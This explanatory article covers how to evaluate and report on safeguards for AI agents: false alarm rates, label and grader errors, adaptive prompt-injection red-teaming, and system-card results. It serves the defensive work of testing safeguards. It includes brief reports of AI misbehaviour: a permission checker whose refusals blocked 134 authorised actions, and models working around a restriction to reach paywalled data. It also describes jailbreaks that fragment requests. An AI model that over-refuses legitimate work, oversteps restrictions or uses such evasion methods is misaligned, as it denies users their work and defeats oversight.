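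Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They replayed recorded actions through the permission checkers of three coding agents. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's checker missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10 with its usual model. But Opus refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 of the 224 authorised actions.

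Developers also need to set the threshold again whenever they retrain the guard. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times with different random seeds, and the threshold that scored best on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### A million actions a day

Suppose an agent service handles a million actions a day, 100 of them attacks, and its pipeline catches 99% of attacks. The usefulness of its alarms depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate:

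| Setting | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe cases, 1% false alarm rate | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| One day of use, 1% false alarm rate | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One day of use, 0.05% false alarm rate | 99 | 500 | 17% |

The first two rows describe the same pipeline. The problem doesn't show up in the test because half the test cases are unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 in actual use. Test sets that are about half unsafe are common. For example, the later version of ATBench by Li and colleagues has 497 unsafe trajectories out of 1,000.

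Shire and Kim calculated how the share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. For a detector with a held-out F1 score above 0.98, 89% of alarms are real when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% are real when one input in a thousand is.

A reviewer who has to read a hundred alarms to find one attack will probably stop reading carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *PromptShield* (2025) evaluates detectors at very low false alarm rates. It treats a rate of 3% as too high for deployment, and the detector with that rate caught only 22.8% of attacks.

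The 1,000 safe cases in the invented pipeline's held-out split are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.05%. By the rule of three, the developers would need about 6,000 safe cases with no false alarms, but ordinary traffic is easy to collect.

### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much the threshold matters. The prototype that resisted thousands of hours of attack in the first bug bounty also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic therefore measured its robustness at a setting too strict to use in a product.

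For a later version, Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the refusal rate on WildChat's longer conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the chosen system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

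In a month-long shadow deployment, where classifiers check real traffic without affecting users, Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system flagged 0.05% of queries. The new design probably accounts for only a small part of the fall from 0.38% with the older design, because their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. Coverage also differed, since the 0.38% comes from classifiers for chemical weapons alone. Sharma and colleagues measured about 1.74% with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

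The four systems that Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed had different refusal rates, which affects the comparison between them. The final system refused 0.050% of traffic and the two-stage system 0.036%, so some of the final system's advantage may come from being stricter. The exchange classifier had a lower vulnerability rate than the oldest design even though it refused about half as much traffic (0.038%).

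A flag rate may count real attacks as well as false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful "without slowing legitimate tasks". But the blocks could equally be false alarms, and the only way to find out is to read a random sample of them.

### How false alarms add up

When any layer can block a case, a safe case gets through only if every layer allows it. The pipeline's false alarm rate is therefore at least the highest rate of any single layer and at most the sum of all the layers' rates. Suppose the invented pipeline's rules wrongly block 2 of the 1,000 safe cases, its guard model 5 and its judge 4. If the guard model and the judge both block one of the same cases, and there is no other overlap, the pipeline wrongly blocks 10 cases in total.

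Layers that make different mistakes rarely miss the same case, but their false alarms also fall on different cases, so the combined total is nearly the sum of each layer's false alarms. Developers who add a layer may have to raise the thresholds of the others to keep that total the same.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks present. One detector flagged 3.5% of the tool results, which affected 12.4% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results, including a message confirming a password update, and affected 59.8% of the tasks.

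A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its rate on tool results. Another detector in Liu's comparison flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to have many on a second agent benchmark, so developers can learn something from tests on another team's agent, though tests on their own agent's traffic are better.

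The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Anthropic's auto mode has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, so a run with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming they are independent. That rate would be unacceptable if each false alarm ended the run. Instead, auto mode returns the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if nobody is there. Any ordinary task that the agent abandons after a block counts against the pipeline.

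### How a 2% labelling error swamps a 1% miss rate

Suppose a pipeline truly misses 1% of unsafe cases and blocks 1% of safe ones. Its test set has 1,000 cases labelled unsafe, but 20 of these labels are wrong and the cases are harmless. The pipeline correctly lets nearly all of the 20 through, and the test counts each one as a miss:

$$\text{counted misses} = 980 \times 0.01 + 20 \times 0.99 \approx 30$$

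The measured miss rate is 3%, and two-thirds of the "misses" are labelling errors. Even a perfect pipeline would score 2%.

Labelling errors can also hide misses. If the same language model labelled both the training and test data, the guard model may have learned the labelling model's mistakes. Suppose 20 unsafe cases in the invented pipeline's test set are labelled "safe", and the guard model has learned to let such cases through. The test counts all 20 as correct. The pipeline has missed 30 of 1,020 unsafe cases, or 2.9%, but its measured miss rate is 1%.

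Developers have to check a random sample of the cases where the label and the pipeline agree, because re-reading the ten recorded misses will not reveal labels that are wrong in the same way as the pipeline. Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 1%, which is as large as the miss rate they are trying to measure.

People don't always agree on the correct label either. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently labelled each of 160 agent trajectories as safe or unsafe, and they disagreed on 20% of them. A GPT-5.4 judge matched the human label in 85.2% of the cases where the two people agreed. Li and colleagues report that when reviewers checked ATBench, only 5 of 1,000 safe or unsafe labels were changed. ATBench's trajectories may have been clearer, or reviewers may be reluctant to overturn an existing label.

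Sometimes a label is correct but depends on information that the pipeline never receives. In Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For instance, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers added the missing rule to each request, the checkers' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false alarm rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Moving a threshold can't improve both rates at once, so much of the original error came from the missing rules.

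### Graders that make mistakes

In red-teaming, a grader, usually a language model, decides whether each attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common graders to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. The graders produced attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

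One grader rated Llama 3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama 2, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another gave the opposite ranking, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. For a grader that scores harm from 1 to 5, counting only the top score as a success reduced the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human labels used as a reference came from a single researcher, so they could also contain errors.

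Grading errors matter most when an attacker makes many tries. If a grader wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless responses a success, an attack with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks that sample many responses do exploit such errors. Its team collected 6,642 responses that one automatic grader had marked as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also reports that the lowest harm score was the most common.) On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance. The team did not check responses that the first grader had marked as harmless, so its data don't measure how many successes that grader missed.

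Graders also often miss successful attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person review 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were difficult for their grader. The grader had detected only 69% of the successful attacks in this sample.

Agents are harder to grade because the harm may not appear in the final answer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted errors in correct runs of a medical agent, producing 416 faulty runs. Six language-model judges that read only the final answer could not detect errors that did not change it, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. The benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

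If developers know a grader's error rates, they can correct for them. Let $q$ be the measured success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it calls successes. The true success rate is then

$$a = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The correction is very sensitive to $f$. With $q$ = 5% and $s$ = 90%, the true rate is 4.5% if $f$ is 1%, but only 1.2% if $f$ is 4%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that a grader's error rates can change with the trajectories it grades, so developers can't generally reuse error rates measured on another agent. The paper recommends having people check a random sample of trajectories from the agent under test.

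### Attacks that fail without being stopped

An attack can also fail because the agent never received it or wasn't capable of carrying it out. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a small banking test in which 4 of 6 attacks succeeded. In the other two runs, the agent never called the tool whose result contained the injection, so those failures were not evidence of resistance.

An attack can fail because the agent is cautious or makes a mistake. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an agent had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The researchers had to tell it to act more independently before they could test the defence properly. AgentDojo's strict scoring counts an attack as failed if the agent tries to send the attacker money but enters the wrong account.

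*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent had a chance to do harm, often because it couldn't navigate a website or log in. Its unsafe rates of 49% to 73% therefore cover only the remaining runs. If 40% of runs fail early and half of the rest are unsafe, the unsafe rate over all runs is 30%, and that overall rate will rise as agents get better at using websites.

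A successful jailbreak can make a model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may still receive poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that hide a request in fragments and disguise the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

Developers can separate these causes by recording how far each attack gets. Suppose that, of the 200 red-team attacks on the invented pipeline, 50 never reach the agent, the pipeline stops 80, the agent tries but fails to carry out 40 that the pipeline let through, and 30 succeed. Although 85% of the attacks fail, the pipeline stops only 80 of the 150 that reach the agent, or 53%. If the developers upgrade to a model that can carry out those 40, the attack success rate will rise from 15% to 35% with no change to the pipeline.

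## What an evaluation report should contain

A developer can run good tests and still mislead people by publishing only the most flattering result. Someone deciding what an agent may do needs to see several results together and know how the developer got each one.

### The specification

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | What the pipeline should prevent, what attackers can do and know, and the target | Some defences held for over 200 rounds of attack and then failed almost completely |
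| System version and layers | Models, settings, thresholds, tools and the order of the layers | Swapping two layers repaired an agent that Chen and colleagues had found broken |
| Corpus and split | Sources, authors of synthetic cases, and how the developers divided the cases | 70% of Akhi's held-out prompts opened in the same way as a training prompt |
| Held-out result | Counts, with an interval that allows for shared templates | A thousand cases from 50 templates may be worth only about 95 |
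| Results by held-out source, tool and attack family | The miss rate for each, including the worst | Fomin's Llama probe missed from 1% to 57% of attacks in unfamiliar datasets |
| Adaptive results | Share of tasks on which attackers succeed after 1, 10 and 100 tries | Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had scored near zero on static attacks |
| Red-team effort | Access, skill, hours, pay and stopping rule | Finding nothing means little if the search was weak |
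| Joint miss rate and each layer's contribution | Misses by the whole pipeline, and with each layer removed | Yang's two Claude judges were worth about 1.3 independent layers |
| False alarms and lost tasks | Rates on real traffic, and ordinary tasks completed with and without the pipeline | One stack stopped every fixed attack and nearly every ordinary task |
| Label quality | Who labelled the cases, and the errors in a random sample | A 2% labelling error can triple a measured miss rate of 1% |
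| Severity | What the successful attacks did, and whether anyone could undo it | A typo in a file and a leaked database each count as one success |
| Gaps | Tools, languages, attack families and harms that nobody tested | No list of attack families is complete |
| Triggers for a new test | Changes to the system or to attackers that make the results out of date | A stronger attacker with more tries raised success against Gemini 4 Argon from 0% to 34% |

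Counts are more useful than percentages alone, because readers can calculate their own intervals from them. Each rate also needs its unit.

Developers should write down the target and the stopping rule before testing starts. Otherwise, they can pick a target that the pipeline already meets, and they may end the red-teaming after a week in which the red-teamers found few problems.

### A completed report

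Suppose the example pipeline protects an office agent that reads email, edits files and pays invoices. Its developers have retrained the pipeline on an attack family that the red team found, and they call the result version 1.1. The figures in this example report are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Report on version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Stops harmful actions by the agent. Attackers control emails or web pages, know the design and have up to 100 tries. Target: success on at most 5% of tasks within 10 tries. |
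| System version and layers | Fixed rules, guard model, then judge; any of them can block. Real tools, in a copy of the company's accounts. |
| Corpus and split | 10,000 unsafe trajectories (4,000 public, 6,000 by three language models) and 10,000 safe ones, plus 200 variants of the new family. Random tenth held out; second test split by template. |
| Held-out result | Random split: 10 of 1,000 missed, 1% (0.2% to 5.6%). Split by template: 300 of 10,000 missed, 3% (1.0% to 8.5%). |
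| Results by held-out source, tool and family | Public attack set: 126 of 700 missed (18%). One model's attacks: 240 of 2,000 (12%). Calendar tools: 6 of 400 (1.5%). New family: 40 of 100 before retraining, 4 of 100 after. |
| Adaptive results | Automated attacker, 40 tasks. Success on 1 task after 1 try; on 6 after 10 tries, 15% (7% to 29%); on 18 after 100 tries, 45% (31% to 60%). |
| Red-team effort | Four outside specialists, 160 paid hours, full design documents, version 1.0. They stopped when the hours ran out. Of 200 attacks, 50 never reached the agent, the pipeline stopped 80, the agent failed to carry out 40, and 30 succeeded. |
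| Joint miss rate and layers | 10 of 1,000 missed by all three; 20 without the rules, 26 without the judge, 42 without the guard model. |
| False alarms and lost tasks | 70 of 5,000 ordinary tasks wrongly blocked, 1.4% (1.1% to 1.8%). Agent completed 402 of 500 test tasks with the pipeline and 410 without it. |
| Label quality | Two people re-read 300 random cases where label and pipeline agreed, and found 3 wrong labels, 1% (0.3% to 2.9%). |
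| Severity | Of the 30 successful attacks, 5 sent money or data outside the company; staff could undo the other 25. |
| Gaps | Languages other than English, runs of more than 50 steps, several agents working together, human red-teaming of version 1.1. |
| Triggers for a new test | A new model, tool, layer or threshold; a much stronger attacker model; a successful attack in use; or three months. |

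The claim "99% of unsafe cases caught" is true of this pipeline, but someone who knew only that would make different decisions from someone who had the report:

| Decision | With the bare claim | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent pay invoices unattended? | Probably | No. Attackers exceeded the 5% limit, and some attacks sent money or data out. |
| Suspend accounts after ten blocked attempts? | Seems unnecessary | Yes. Success falls from 45% to 15% if an attacker gets 10 tries instead of 100. |
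| Remove the rules, which miss half of all attacks? | Tempting | No. Misses would double. |
| How many wrongly blocked tasks to expect? | Unknown | About 140 a day, if the agent handles 10,000 tasks. |
| What to work on next? | More cases like those in the corpus | Attacks from new sources and authors |

Both readers would still turn the pipeline on, because it stops many attacks and disrupts only 8 of 500 ordinary tasks. They would disagree about how much the agent should be allowed to do while it is running.

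Better results could have justified giving the agent more freedom, but 40 tasks would have been too few to show that the pipeline met its target. Even if the attacker had failed on all 40, the true success rate could have been as high as 7.5% by the rule of three. The developers would need at least 60 tasks with no successes to support a limit of 5%, so they should choose the number of tasks based on the target.

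### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

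These steps cover the claim, the layers, red-teaming, repeat testing and access safeguards. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all, so a company that vets its customers should list that vetting as a layer. The institute's summary of the steps does not mention the origin of the training data, intervals, false alarms or label quality. The summary is about misuse by users, so agent developers also have to add prompt injections and the agent's own mistakes to the threat model.

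The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of how to use evaluation evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who writes one has to explain why the test results justify the release, rather than only list scores.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, adds some of the missing items: false alarm rates on harmless prompts, results by category of risk, and a measure of how well a model performs after someone has bypassed its safeguards. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms and groups of customers.

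The *Issue Brief* on early best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing both the complete system and the underlying model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. Every version with full production safeguards refused SecureBio's requests about evading biological screening, but an early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused. Testing only the complete system would have missed this weakness in the model. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request.

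SecureBio also gives the dates of its access, so readers can judge how much time it had. It started on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

### Prompt injection in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives prompt-injection results for several kinds of task and different numbers of attempts. The added safeguard in most of these tests was the probes that scan tool results in auto mode, but in the browser test it was auto mode as a whole.

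| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tries per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | not given |
| The same | 15 | 1.0% | not given |
| Browser, attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
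| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

A reader who saw only one of these rows could think the model almost invulnerable or almost defenceless, depending on the row. The results also look different when counted by attempt or by scenario. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. That would be a big improvement for an operator who can ban attackers after a few tries. But attackers with 200 tries still succeeded in 36 scenarios, so the probes do little to stop someone that persistent.

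Anthropic also shows how much test results depend on the system's exact configuration. A classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests sends some of Fable 5.1's traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests without probes, all the stronger coding attacker's successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier therefore seems to have made the system more vulnerable to these attacks, although the rerouted requests may also have been harder to resist.

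The card also corrects an earlier error. Gray Swan, which supplies the automated attacker, had labelled some runs "without thinking" even though a changed default had left the models' extended reasoning on. This setting can affect the results a good deal, as the stronger attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking and 40% without it.

Compared with the specification, the prompt-injection section is strong on the threat model, the configuration and the number of tries. It gives no intervals, no false alarm rates for the probes and no count of ordinary tasks lost, though Anthropic has published false alarm rates for auto mode elsewhere. It covers severity only for the browser test, where staff checked that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario. Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat the probes and the action classifier "independently",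 but does not report how many attacks each one misses, so readers cannot tell how far their misses overlap.

Other developers had published less by the spring. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through one kind of connection, and that Google gave no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a section on prompt injection and separate sections on static and multi-turn jailbreaks.

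### A minimum version for small teams

A team of three people can't afford all this. But several items cost almost nothing, because they only require developers to write down what they already know. In order of value, a small team could do the following:

1. State the claim, the threat model and the gaps. This takes an afternoon and keeps readers from applying the results to things that nobody tested.
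2. Attack the assembled system adaptively. Someone who did not build the pipeline could spend two days on 20 tasks with an automated attacker, and report successes after 1, 10 and 100 tries.
3. Run a few hundred ordinary tasks with and without the pipeline, and count the false alarms and lost tasks.
4. Withhold the source or author that differs most from the rest, retrain once, and report the miss rate on it.
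5. Give the held-out counts with an interval, and each layer's misses.
6. Re-read 100 random labels.

Although most teams calculate the held-out score first, it comes fifth here because it provides so little information about new attacks. It is still worth including, since the team already has it.

Even a test on only 20 tasks is worth running, because it is good at exposing a bad defence. If an attacker could succeed on half of all such tasks, the chance of failing on all 20 would be about one in a million. But if the attacker does fail on all 20, the true success rate could still be 14%.

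A team that buys its guard model can save work by asking the seller for the guard's results on held-out sources and authors. The team still has to test the assembled system itself, because the seller does not know which other layers and tools it uses.

### What to publish and what to keep private

A detailed report could help attackers. Even if it omits the text of every attack, a high miss rate for one family of attacks suggests where to start. To reduce this risk, developers can publish rates, numbers of attempts and broad categories, and share the working attacks only with people who can fix the weakness. If a category is itself a strong hint, they can name it after fixing the problem.

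Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by the company's models, such as working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency.

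Withholding the rates themselves would protect very little, because an attacker can find a weakness by trying, while a customer usually can't. When details are kept private, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of them. The AI Security Institute recommends giving a third party access to the full record, which can reduce this problem. Developers can also state that they have left something out. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions two further observations by outside testers that it cannot describe without the testers' permission, and says it considers these observations less concerning than an incident it does describe.

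### The wish for one number

Customers and managers often want a single score to compare products, but the ranking can depend on the test. With probes switched on, the older coding attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 2.05% against Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 looked safer. The stronger attacker reversed the order, succeeding in 18.21% of attempts against Opus 5 and 12.80% against Fable 5.1.

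Readers can easily assume that a good score on one kind of task applies to others. When Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, the news site The Decoder limited its headline to browsers: *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A reader who remembered only "solved" would be surprised that the stronger attacker later succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios, even with probes.

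Comparisons with an earlier model are also hard to interpret without that model's scores. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, which doesn't show how well either model did. A favourable summary can also draw attention away from bad results later in the report. According to the Norwegian research institute Simula, researchers who analysed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found that it reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

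GovAI's report outlines a compromise: evaluators combine several results into a "safeguard level" for each deployment. These levels would be easier to compare than 13 items. But the level should depend on the worst result, not the average, because attackers will choose the weakest point.

A one-sentence summary should give both the success rate of adaptive attacks and the false alarm rate. For the invented pipeline, it could be "Attackers who knew the design succeeded on 15% of tasks within ten tries, and the pipeline wrongly blocked 1.4% of ordinary tasks."
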